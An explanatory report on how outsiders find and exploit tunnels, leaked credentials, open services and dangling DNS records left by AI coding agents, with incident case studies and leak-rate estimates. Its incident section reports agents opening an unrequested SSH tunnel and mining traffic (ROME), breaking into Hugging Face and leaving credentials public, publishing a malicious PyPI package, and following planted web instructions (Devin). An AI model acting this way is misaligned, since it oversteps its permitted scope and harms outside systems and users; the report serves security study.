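# How outside attackers find and exploit tunnels, credentials and services left open by AI agents

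## What an accidental exposure is and how an outsider comes to use it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account, over many steps. Programmers use agents to write and test code and, increasingly, to run servers. Some of that work connects a private machine to the internet, and the connection can outlast the task. An exposure is anything that lets a stranger on the internet reach or use a system its owner meant to keep private. An agent-created exposure is one that an agent produced by its own action, without its user asking for the system to be open.

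Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to show a colleague a sales dashboard running on the developer's laptop. The agent starts a tunnel, which gives the dashboard a public web address, and sends the address to the colleague. The colleague looks at the dashboard for ten minutes, but nobody stops the tunnel afterwards. The security company Elastic described a similar case on a real Mac in July 2026, though it could not tell from its records what the user had intended.

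The developer in the example asked for one colleague to see the dashboard. The exposure is any access beyond that, whether by other people who get the address or at any time after the colleague has finished. The concern here is outsiders, meaning human attackers with no link to the agent, its developer or its user. They can get in through a tunnel, a leaked credential, a service that accepts connections from the whole internet, or a domain name whose target no longer exists.

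### Tunnels

Home routers and company firewalls usually drop connections that arrive uninvited from outside, but they let machines inside connect outward. A tunnel is a connection opened from inside a private network that lets traffic from outside flow back in. The common form relies on a broker, a company whose servers stand between the private machine and the public. Bector (2021), in *Quick Tunnels*, described how the free version from the network company Cloudflare works, having built it as an intern there:

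1. Someone runs a single command on the laptop, naming the local service to publish.
2. The tunnel program, cloudflared, opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare. No account is necessary.
3. Cloudflare generates a random name under its own domain and returns it to the program. It also adds an entry to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, that ties the name to this tunnel.
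4. A visitor opens the name in a browser. The request goes to Cloudflare, runs back down the connection that the laptop already holds open, and reaches the dashboard.

The firewall never has to admit an incoming connection. Other brokers work in much the same way. For *How Cybercriminals Abuse Cloud Tunneling Services*, Flores, Hilt and Remorin put a test chat server behind ngrok, by far the most popular broker in their 2021 data. The machine connected only to ngrok's servers, over an encrypted connection, but visitors could still log in and use the chat as if they were on the same network.

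By default, anyone with the address can reach the service, according to Cloudflare's *Quick Tunnels* documentation. Cloudflare has since added an option, announced in *Protect Quick Tunnels with email authentication*, that makes visitors enter a one-time code from their email, but somebody has to switch it on. Cloudflare also warns, in its guide *Share a local dev server*, that a tunnel does not isolate the machine behind it, and that one popular development set-up can expose source files and project structure along with the page. If the application passes requests on to internal services, a visitor may reach those too.

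The only protection left is the random name in the address, which a stranger cannot guess simply by trying names in order. This protection fails once the address appears in public code or on a web page, where, as Flores and colleagues point out, an attacker can search for it.

A quick tunnel also works only while its program is running, and restarting the program gives it a different address. Shutting a laptop every evening therefore closes most forgotten tunnels on it, but tunnels on a server that is always on stay open. Bector wrote that the redesigned tunnels could last for months.

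### Why a reverse SSH tunnel is often less open than it sounds

SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands there. In a reverse SSH tunnel, a private machine logs in to a remote machine and sets it to listen on a port, a numbered channel for network traffic. The remote machine forwards any connection to that port back to the private machine, so whoever controls the remote machine has a way in to the private one.

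Outsiders usually can't reach a port forwarded to a remote machine through an SSH tunnel. According to the OpenBSD project, which maintains the most widely used SSH software, the remote machine by default attaches the forwarded port to its loopback address, which only programs on that machine can reach. A stranger who probes the machine from the internet finds nothing on that port, and would have to get into the machine some other way before using the tunnel.

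The administrator of the far machine can change this with a setting called GatewayPorts. The default, "no", allows connections to the port only from the far machine itself. The value "yes" allows connections from anyone who can reach the far machine, and the guide *SSH Tunneling* explains that this includes anyone on the internet if the machine is publicly reachable. A third value, "clientspecified", lets the machine that requests the tunnel choose.

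Two nearly identical commands can have very different results. One forwards a port to a private server, where strangers can't see it. The other forwards it to localhost.run, a free broker that customers reach over SSH, which gives the port a public web address within seconds. An incident report that mentions only "a reverse SSH tunnel" therefore doesn't establish that an outsider could get in, because that depends on which server the tunnel connected to.

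### Leaked credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. The system itself may be public by design. A cloud provider, for example, accepts commands from anywhere in the world if they carry a valid key, so the exposure is a copy of the key in a place where strangers can read it. An agent can put one there by committing a settings file to a public code repository or pasting a log into a public bug report.

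An outsider who finds the key does not need to break in. AWS warns in *Secure access keys* that anyone who has a customer's keys has the same level of access as the customer. Agents are vulnerable to this because, as Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator*, they inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, and most of those credentials work from any machine, for anything they permit.

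A stranger may have copied the key before the file was taken down, so the key itself has to stop working. Long-term AWS keys stay valid until the owner revokes them, while temporary ones expire after a short period. An owner can also limit a key to expected networks, which makes a leaked copy nearly useless anywhere else.

### Services open on every address

A program that offers a service over a network has to listen on an address. Most computers have a loopback address, which only the machine itself can reach, and at least one address for the surrounding network. Many development tools listen on all of them unless the user picks one.

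Docker, which runs software in isolated packages called containers, is a good example. Its ordinary command for making a container's port available publishes the port on every address of the host. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* documentation calls this "insecure by default" and explains that putting 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, before the port number keeps the port private. The small web server that ships with Python behaves similarly. According to Python's *http.server* documentation, a one-line command starts it on all interfaces and serves every file in the current folder. The server also follows symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere, so it can serve files from outside the folder.

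Whether this matters depends on where the machine is, which the command itself doesn't show. If an agent runs the Python line to view a test report on a laptop at home, other devices on the home network can open the folder. If it runs the same line on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can open the folder, including any password file stored beside the report.

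A service is dangerously exposed when it listens on every address and has no login, because the first stranger to connect can use it straight away. An outsider can do little with a database that listens on every address but requires a strong password. Strangers can find an open service without a leaked link. IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing scheme, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all.

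### Dangling records

A dangling record is an entry in the domain name system (DNS) that still points to a resource its owner has given up. Microsoft explains the problem with an invented company, Contoso, which sets up a web application on Microsoft's cloud. The cloud assigns the application a long technical name, and Contoso adds a DNS record that points greatapp.contoso.com to it. Later somebody deletes the application, which frees the technical name, but forgets to remove the record. In what is called subdomain hijacking, an outsider notices this and creates a new application under the same technical name, and everyone who visits greatapp.contoso.com then lands on a page the outsider controls.

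The outsider can now use Contoso's name for phishing without having entered any of its machines. Many sites share login cookies across all their subdomains, so the outsider may also be able to collect those cookies from people who visit the hijacked one. Encryption does not prevent this, because the outsider can obtain a valid certificate for the name. If the record is for mail, the outsider may receive messages meant for the company.

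This kind of exposure arises when an agent deletes a test deployment but leaves behind the DNS record that pointed to it. Providers have made some of these leftover records harder to exploit. Microsoft, for example, reserves the names of certain deleted services for their former owner for a time, and lets customers add a verification record that blocks other accounts from taking over a name. These protections cover only particular services, and the owner often has to set them up beforehand.

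### From creation to closure

An exposure is created when a tunnel comes up, a key ends up in a public file, a service starts listening, or the resource a name points to disappears. Discovery is a stranger's first contact with the exposure, and exploitation is the first harmful use. Closure comes when somebody shuts the exposure or it lapses on its own, as a temporary key does.

Three durations start when an exposure is created. Time to discovery ends at the first contact by a stranger, time to exploitation ends at the first harmful use, and exposure time ends when the exposure is closed. An exposure causes harm only if someone exploits it before it is closed. A completely open tunnel that lives for an hour can therefore be safe in practice if strangers typically need a day to find its address. If attackers would use a leaked key within minutes, revoking it the same afternoon is too late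 to prevent serious harm. Closing an exposure also does not remove an intruder who has already installed another way in.

Discovery and harm should be counted separately, though much writing on security treats them as the same moment. Programs constantly probe public addresses, some of them for researchers who never act on the results, so a first contact may mean only that a machine responded. An outsider can find a login page and get no further, or get in without any barrier and find nothing they want. For example, a dashboard of one shop's sales is useless to someone who wants computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

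Attackers who only read data leave very little trace, so exploitation can also go uncounted. If an outsider opens the developer's dashboard and copies the figures, the visit looks much like the colleague's in the log. A count of confirmed break-ins therefore understates the danger by an amount that is hard to estimate, while treating every contact as an attack overstates it.

### Who opened it

Reports about agents and exposed systems often run together cases that have different causes.

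In some cases, the agent created the exposure. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent model called ROME, contains the clearest published example. During training, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud server to an external address, though the task did not require it. The paper does not identify what was at the far end, so, given the default described above, quite possibly no stranger could have used the tunnel. The case still belongs here because the agent opened the tunnel without being asked.

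In other cases, a person exposed the agent's own software. Many people run agents on rented servers and want to reach them from a phone or another office, so they put the control page online. ClawHub's *Cloudflare Agent Tunnel*, an add-on for the agent program OpenClaw, gives each agent its own web address. If the control page has no login, strangers may be able to command the agent. That is a serious exposure, but it comes from a human mistake, the same kind people have made with databases and cameras for decades.

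Sometimes an attacker tricked the agent into opening something. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case involving Devin, a coding agent with a tool for publishing ports during testing. An attacker hid instructions on a website. When Devin visited the site, it followed them. It started a web server that gave access to its entire file system, made the server public, and sent the attacker the address.

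Only exposures that agents create by themselves are direct evidence of how often agents leave things open by accident. Agent software that people have put online is a useful comparison because it shows how strangers treat such systems once they can reach them. The Devin case is evidence of neither, because the attacker arranged the opening and was sent the address, and so didn't have to search or wait. Counting it as an accident would make discovery look certain and instant.

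Investigators can't always tell whether an exposure was accidental. Elastic showed that the tunnel on the Mac came from a session under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but could not establish whether the user had asked for remote access to the dashboard.

### Why evidence about human mistakes has to serve

Outside researchers cannot scan the internet for exposures made by agents and watch what happens to them, because a scan does not identify who or what created an exposure. It can show that a database at a certain address answers without a password, but not whether a person or an agent ran the command that left it open. Ganesan lists this as a general failure of current systems, in which services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human because both use the same credentials. Telling them apart is hardly easier on the machine itself, because the agent's commands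 appear in security software under the developer's account, as Elastic notes in a guide to auditing coding agents.

An outsider who finds an open database or a working cloud key usually cannot tell whether an agent or a person left it there, and has no reason to treat it differently if an agent did. A stranger should therefore be about as likely to find and use a service exposed by an agent as one exposed by a person, provided it is the same service, at the same kind of address, open for the same length of time. This is a fairly strong reason to apply decades of evidence on exposures made by people to those made by agents.

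It covers what happens after an exposure exists, not how many exposures there are. Setting up a tunnel used to require an account, a domain and some patience, but now takes a one-line command. Cloudflare advertises its quick tunnels for coding agents, with machine-readable output. An agent that needs a public address to test something can get one in seconds, many times a day. Counts of human mistakes don't measure how often this leaves something exposed.

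An agent's exposures could last for less time than a person's, or for more. A lot of what agents start ends with the session, while a person might set up a server and keep it for years. But agents can also make exposures last, as in the session that Elastic examined, where the agent installed start-up entries on the Mac to keep the tunnels alive and a watchdog that checked every minute.

When an agent leaves something exposed, possibly nobody knows, and this is the most worrying difference from exposures that employees create. Flores and colleagues noted that administrators have long been unaware of tunnels that employees start, but the employee at least knew. Developers often turn off the prompts that ask them to approve each of an agent's commands, because the prompts slow the work down. A developer who never saw the command that opened a tunnel has no particular reason to look for the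 tunnel later. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes, only as an anecdote, three developers on one team who had turned off the prompts while their agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents then deleted tables there, though this turned out to be harmless.

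## Incident reports: what AI agents have left open

Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elastic have each published a detailed account of agents that opened or published something, in most cases without being asked. None of the four mentions an outsider exploiting what the agents exposed. In at least two other cases, outsiders did exploit such an exposure, each time taking a key to a paid AI service and running up large charges with it.

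### ROME's tunnel

*Let It Flow* reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers used to train Alibaba's ROME model. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the model's activity. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.

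The researchers' most striking finding was the reverse SSH tunnel. They write that the agent both set it up and used it, and they consider it a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They do not report who controlled the far end, how long the connection lasted, or whether anyone connected back through it.

An SSH server ordinarily accepts a tunnel only from someone who can log in. The agent therefore needed either an account on the remote machine, which would have kept strangers out by default, or a public broker such as localhost.run. The published facts fit either possibility. The ROME incident is good evidence that an agent can open a tunnel unprompted, but it doesn't show whether strangers find such tunnels.

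### What OpenAI's agents left behind

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test exercises. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mainly covers the break-in, but it also records what the agents left open.

| What the agents left | Who could reach it | From | Until |
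|---|---|---|---|
| Public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud | Potentially anyone on the internet | July 19 | No date given; OpenAI blocked new ones on July 20 |
| 22 administrator accounts | Someone with the login details and access to OpenAI's internal systems | At least one on July 19; no dates for the rest | July 20 |
| Credentials, attack files and results in a third party's public repository | Anyone on the internet | July 9 to 13 | Removal began on July 19 or 20 |
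| Signing-key material in the cache of an internal package server | Anyone who could reach the server, with no login | About July 13 | July 20, when OpenAI cut off access from its test environment |

The load balancers come closest to an accident that a coding agent might cause in ordinary work. A load balancer accepts traffic at one address and passes it to the machines behind it. The agents used credentials they had taken to create public load balancers, and OpenAI writes that this may have exposed a limited part of its test infrastructure. The load balancers existed for about a day if responders removed them in the same clean-up that blocked new ones.

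The administrator accounts were probably less open, since a stranger would have needed both the login details and a way into OpenAI's network. But they show that such leftovers can last for days after somebody has seen a warning. On June 26, agents created two earlier accounts with administrator powers on the package server, an internal machine from which test environments fetch software. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agent activity on the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The accounts lasted until July 5, when OpenAI took the server offline after an outage.

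Outsiders could get the material in public repositories without breaking in. From July 9 to 13, the agents stored credentials and attack files in somebody else's account on a file-hosting service. They had found its login in an archive of a public paste site, where people share snippets of text. They also copied private Hugging Face data into public datasets on the same platform. Some of this data was encrypted, including one archive that an agent had split into five parts, but other agents committed rows from a private dataset directly into a public one. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up.

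One of the public datasets served as a command channel. A script on Hugging Face's compromised machines checked it every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results there, along with temporary cloud credentials. Agents in a separate test read four of the result files that evening, and any visitor could have done the same. Changing the instructions would have required write access, but the agents had been using user keys that people had already leaked, 14 of them from a single public dataset. A stranger with the right key might therefore have been able to give the machines orders, much as criminals sometimes seize each other's command channels.

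OpenAI documents one clear case of agents using what other agents had left behind. On July 13, agents took the package server's signing key. The server uses this key to mark access tokens as genuine, so anyone with a copy can forge them. A copy stayed in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in, together with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On July 19, agents running on a different model, in a separate test, found all this and used it to make themselves administrators.

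Those agents were already inside the network and working against the same server as their predecessors, so the six-day gap does not indicate how soon an outsider would find a key. The episode does show that someone else can use what an agent leaves behind without that agent's help. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have closed the opening, because the next agents could still create new administrator tokens at will.

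OpenAI describes no use of any of this by human attackers. This is weak evidence that nobody downloaded the public files, because a download would appear only in the hosting platform's logs, if anywhere. The incident is also a poor guide to how agents behave in everyday work, because these agents were given a hacking task and ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's released products. The model behind most of the activity was also a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

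### A tunnel the user may have wanted

In July 2026, Elastic examined a developer's Mac on which an agent had an ordinary-looking task. In a Claude Code session with approval prompts bypassed, the agent published a local dashboard through localhost.run and through a Cloudflare quick tunnel. The project folder also contained a copy of ngrok. The agent repeatedly requested the public login page until it responded, logged in with a username and password, and fetched figures labelled "spend" and "ads". It then installed start-up entries for the dashboard's server, the tunnels and the watchdog.

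Much of this looks like an intrusion. A program was sending a password to an anonymous free web address in a loop that resembled malware reporting to its controller, and its status messages were in Cyrillic script. Elastic's software had also been flagging tunnel and VPN programs on the machine since July 20, three days before the session.

It also looks like the work of a developer who had an agent set up a way to check advertising costs remotely. An agent that has just published a page would naturally test whether the page loads and the login works. Elastic does not choose between the two readings. The innocent one seems more likely, because someone who wanted a dashboard to stay reachable would create a set of start-up entries named after a single application. In that case the user wanted the tunnels, and they were an agent-created exposure only if the user had expected something more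 private than an address that works for anyone.

A stranger who had the address would have reached a login page, which is much better protection than the random name in the address. But because of the start-up entries, the tunnels would not have closed on their own, and Elastic does not report when they closed. Its analysts found them through an alert about start-up entries that an AI tool had created and through a search for traffic to domains with a bad reputation. They report no visit by an outsider.

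### Fifteen systems in an hour

In Anthropic's best-known incident, an agent published something that did not give access to a private system. The incident still shows how quickly automated systems pick up what becomes public.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was asked to break into a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company's setup guide listed a Python package for new developers to install, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's own defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

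In a follow-up on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it believes all 15 were scanners run by security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. The first outsiders to reach the package therefore seem to have been defenders, not attackers or ordinary users. One scanner leaked its own access credentials to the package, and Claude used them to get into the security company's live database.

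The first download came within an hour at most, but Anthropic does not give its time. Outsiders are less likely to find a tunnel that quickly, because a random address is not publicly listed unless somebody posts the link, whereas every new Python package appears in one public registry that security companies and criminals can watch. The PyPI case is a better guide to how quickly strangers find keys in public code, since they can also watch that code as it is published.

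The earliest of the three incidents in the July report dated from April, but Anthropic found it only on July 24. By the time it published the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had detected anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. In one of these break-ins, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database of real customer or business records. A forgotten tunnel does no damage by itself, so it could easily go unnoticed for as long as these break-ins did.

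Anthropic has since looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, reports that models had used various misconfigurations in their test environments, though none of this compromised outside systems. This is almost the reverse of the problem covered here, since the agents were using openings they had come across rather than leaving them for others.

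*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not describe Claude leaving anything open either. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The lack of exposures on this list is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic first searched for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and then for cases in which a model had dealt with real websites or systems in unintended ways. A tunnel that worked as designed and that nobody closed might not stand out in either search.

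### When outsiders did get in

The best-documented case of outsiders using an opening comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlling them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was deliberately on the public internet but required a Google login. It was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it and a person accepted the code without much review. A flaw in the code switched off the login without warning, and for several days anybody could open the dashboard.

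METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found it through certificate transparency lists. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the organisations that issue certificates record new ones in public logs. Anyone can therefore see a new site's name at about the time the site goes online, even if nobody links to it. An attacker can search these logs for names that suggest AI agents and then try each site. METR believes this attacker was doing this to collect keys.

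The attacker opened the dashboard and asked an agent to reveal its API key, the credential it used to access an AI model. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen credentials to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR these credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value rather than money METR lost, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out.

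The free credits help explain why the theft lasted so long. METR had no bill to watch and could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. Its staff regularly run very large experiments, so they were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and not every staff member could see the requests the developer was rejecting on the internal usage dashboard. Eventually someone realised that no experiment accounted for the increase. METR then shut down the server and replaced its credentials. Its security consultant checked the findings, and the investigation found no compromise beyond the one key.

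METR does not report how long the dashboard had been open when the attacker arrived, so the case shows only that the attacker took at most several days to reach it. The harm continued long after the exposure ended because the attacker already had a working key.

Whether this counts as an agent-created exposure is debatable. The researcher wanted a public page with a login, but the AI-written code produced one without it. A person also chose to put METR's key on a personal server and to deploy code that nobody had checked. METR responded to those choices by tightening its rules on using METR credentials outside its own systems and introducing a security review for researchers who put applications online.

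The other case fits the definition better, though the evidence is thinner. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a physician who was not a professional programmer describes building a medical app with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The physician had told the agent to flag unsafe practices and propose safer alternatives, and it had agreed in writing. The agent then wrote a configuration for Vite, a tool that packages a web application's code for the browser, that copied the app's secret key for Google's Gemini models into the package. Every visitor's browser downloads that package, so any visitor could find the key. According to the post, someone used it and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

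This is one person's account, with no dates for the leak, the first misuse or the discovery. But the mechanism is plausible, and the author includes the configuration lines that caused the leak. The author also accepts responsibility for deploying the app, so the account isn't just an attempt to blame the agent.

In Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*, a thief used a small team's key to run up a much larger bill, $82,000 in 48 hours. The team normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. Nobody has established how the key leaked, so the case shouldn't be counted as an agent's mistake. Some commenters guessed that the key was in a public code repository, but the developers deny knowingly exposing it. The case does show how fast a stolen key can cost money. This thief spent about $41,000 a day, and METR's thief averaged nearly $29,000. At those rates, noticing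 the theft a day earlier saves tens of thousands of dollars.

In all three thefts, the attackers wanted access to an AI model, which they can use or resell immediately. An agent needs this access to run, so a machine that hosts an agent usually holds a key or login worth stealing, even if nothing else on it would interest an attacker.

An exposure can also attract determined attackers without causing harm. In May 2026, hackers ran a sustained campaign against METR, using agents to search for weaknesses, including by scanning newly deployed services. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The queries should have returned only public data, but a bug made unpublished test results accessible. The attackers probed this part of the site in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher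 found and reported it, and METR paid a reward.

METR had taken the faulty service down early in the attack for other reasons, and put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers never tried it again. METR does not attribute this exposure to an agent, so it isn't a third case of an agent leaving something open. It is still a useful contrast to the dashboard theft, because here skilled and motivated attackers tried an exposed service and got nothing from it.

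### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

We can't calculate how often agents leave something open from the physician's post or METR's dashboard, because neither comes with the number of agent sessions in which this could have happened. Nobody knows how many other people deployed similar apps in the same month without leaking a key.

Some of the AI companies' reviews do include a total, but they count break-ins or unsanctioned actions rather than what agents left open. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

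The results differ by a factor of thousands because the tests and definitions differ. The institute gave one model a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards switched off, and it counted any action beyond the scope of the test that affected somebody real. Anthropic's total includes every run that might have had internet access, but its six cases are only those in which Claude gained unauthorised access. Neither figure measures how often agents left a tunnel running at the end of a session.

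Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them in a second stage. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The sample is very large, but it again measures a different event. Anthropic has published no total for the milder behaviours in its October report. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, and that the review was still going on.

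Which cases are known also depends heavily on who was looking. Alibaba had a managed firewall, OpenAI had monitoring tools, Anthropic had stored transcripts, and Elastic had its own software on the Mac. Many people who use coding agents have nothing comparable. Even Anthropic did not begin its search until two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, when one of Anthropic's own incidents was already six months old. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to find its incidents.

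Victims tend to notice theft that costs them money. A stolen AI key eventually leads to a bill or a surge in usage, which is roughly how both confirmed cases came to light. Copying a customer list through a forgotten tunnel causes no such surge, so attackers who want AI credits are probably overrepresented in the confirmed cases, and many who only read data are probably missing.

Published cases also overstate how often an ordinary exposure ends in harm. A company that finds a tunnel which ran for a week without a single visitor has little reason to write about it, whereas a $600,000 theft makes a good story and a useful warning. Even so, the total number of harmful exposures is almost certainly higher than the number on record.

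## Counting exposures in software that agents write and run

The incident reports lack the totals needed to calculate how often exposures occur. Researchers can calculate a rate from public code, at least for leaked keys, because they can count both the changes that agents helped to write and the keys in those changes.

### Secrets in public code

Programmers save their work as commits, each a recorded set of changes. Anyone can read the commits of a public project on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans these commits for secrets, its term for credentials written directly into files. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public commits from 2025. The report puts the leak rate at 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code and 1.5% for all commits.

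Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per thousand commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without AI. By December it had fallen to 13, practically the same as theirs. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the decline seems to have started earlier.

These figures aren't quite consistent, because the yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per thousand, is higher than the rate in the worst month, which an average can't be. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. The monthly series is probably the better guide, since it shows the trend and compares Claude Code with people over the same months.

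Part of the gap came from the size of the commits, since a longer commit has more places where a key could appear. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as people's. Even when its leak rate peaked, Claude Code may have leaked only slightly more per line than people did.

Not all of these secrets work. GitGuardian counts every match for keys with a distinctive format, but for types of key that produce many false alarms, it counts only those it judges valid when they first appear. It found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. The true share could be higher, because many services offer no automatic way to test a key.

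*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite of GitGuardian's headline. The study examined pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) from December 2024 to July 2025. Patterns that look like hard-coded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

The two studies' findings conflict less than this suggests. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,570 of the 7,708 agent pull requests that Kraishan checked for such patterns, and only 0.5% of Codex's contained one. Claude Code's share was 3.3%, which is above the human rate, as it was in GitGuardian's data. But that is only about eight of 241 pull requests, and Claude Code's were also far larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52. Kraishan looked only at projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, and the maintainers of such projects may be unusually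 careful. Kraishan also didn't test whether the credentials worked.

There is therefore little reason to think that agents in general leak more keys per change than people do. Claude Code probably did in mid-2025, largely because it made bigger changes. The total number of leaks can still grow if agents make code easier to produce. In 2025, public commits rose by 43% and newly leaked secrets by 34%.

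Neither study establishes who put the key in the file. A developer may have pasted it into the code before the agent touched the project, or told the agent to put it there. A person also made the final decision to publish most commits with an AI co-author, so GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool. Official instructions are sometimes at fault too, since several popular MCP guides show the key inside a settings file that developers often publish with the rest of the project.

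### Which commits count as AI-assisted

GitGuardian labels a commit as AI-assisted if it comes from a known AI account or if its message has a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address. Many tools add this line automatically, but users can often remove it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace the line with any text, and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets them turn it off. One popular code editor changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases.

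A count that relies on one kind of label can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several signals and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. The AI's account name alone would have identified only 3.3% of them. In an earlier snapshot, from December 2024, Cursor had left settings files in 28,909 projects but no commits recognisable as its work, so GitGuardian's method would have counted all of Cursor's work there as human.

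The measured share of commits with declared AI involvement also depends on which projects are counted. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found a share of 4.13% for widely used software packages in the first half of 2026. Using the same method, it found a share of about 1% for fifteen large projects from an earlier analysis.

Software can't reliably tell from the code alone whether an agent wrote an unsigned commit. Horikawa and colleagues removed the agents' signatures from a collection of 7.8 million commits and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. Agents had signed about 6% of the recent commits. When the best program flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only a third of the time.

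Undeclared agent work therefore ends up in the "human" group. If agents leak more than people, this makes the gap look smaller than it is. But people who leave the default label on may be less experienced, and might leak more keys with or without an agent. That would make the gap look larger than it is, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Scanners also miss some keys that agents leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. A skill can contain a password within an ordinary English instruction, or print one to the output that the model reads. According to the paper, existing detectors don't cover either case because their designers expected secrets to appear as strings in program code.

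### From leaks per commit to leaks per session

A developer doesn't usually think in commits. A more useful figure is how many keys a thousand agent sessions would leak, which takes four assumptions:

1. Each session produces two commits. This is a guess, and a long session could easily produce ten.
2. One session in four publishes its commits in a public project. This is also a guess. Companies keep most of their code private, so their share would be lower.
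3. Every thousand commits contain 13 secrets, Claude Code's rate in December 2025. This assumes that other agents, newer models and undeclared commits have the same rate.
4. Of those secrets, 8.8% work, as in the MCP settings files.

A thousand sessions then produce 2,000 commits, of which 500 are public. These contain 6.5 secrets, of which about 0.6 work. On these assumptions, roughly one agent session in 1,750 leaks a working key to the public.

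The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every session were on a public project, every secret worked and the rate were the August peak of 31, the same thousand sessions would leak 62 working keys, about a hundred times as many. The largest part of this range comes from uncertainty about what share of secrets work, which researchers could reduce by testing a sample of keys from agents' commits.

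The calculation gives the number of leaked keys, not the share of sessions with a leak, and one commit can contain several keys. It also includes keys that the user put in the code. At December's rate, people working alone would have leaked about as many keys over the same number of commits.

### Applications that agents build

An agent's code can also give strangers access without leaking a key, as the code behind METR's dashboard did. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) measured how common such problems are in applications already online.

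The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable (a website that builds applications from written requests) had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that had a working public address. AI tools searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers then checked each suspected flaw against the code and the live site.

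Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, 64% failed to restrict who could reach some data or function, and 51.5% had a fault in how they checked users' identity. One application's sign-in page let in anyone who entered a registered email address, without checking the password. The code contained a comment to add the check later.

These percentages overlap, so they can't be added. Some of the flaws may be usable only by people who already have an account, so the percentages also don't measure how many applications have no login. But they are high enough that an AI-built application that handles private data is probably worth checking for security flaws before it goes online.

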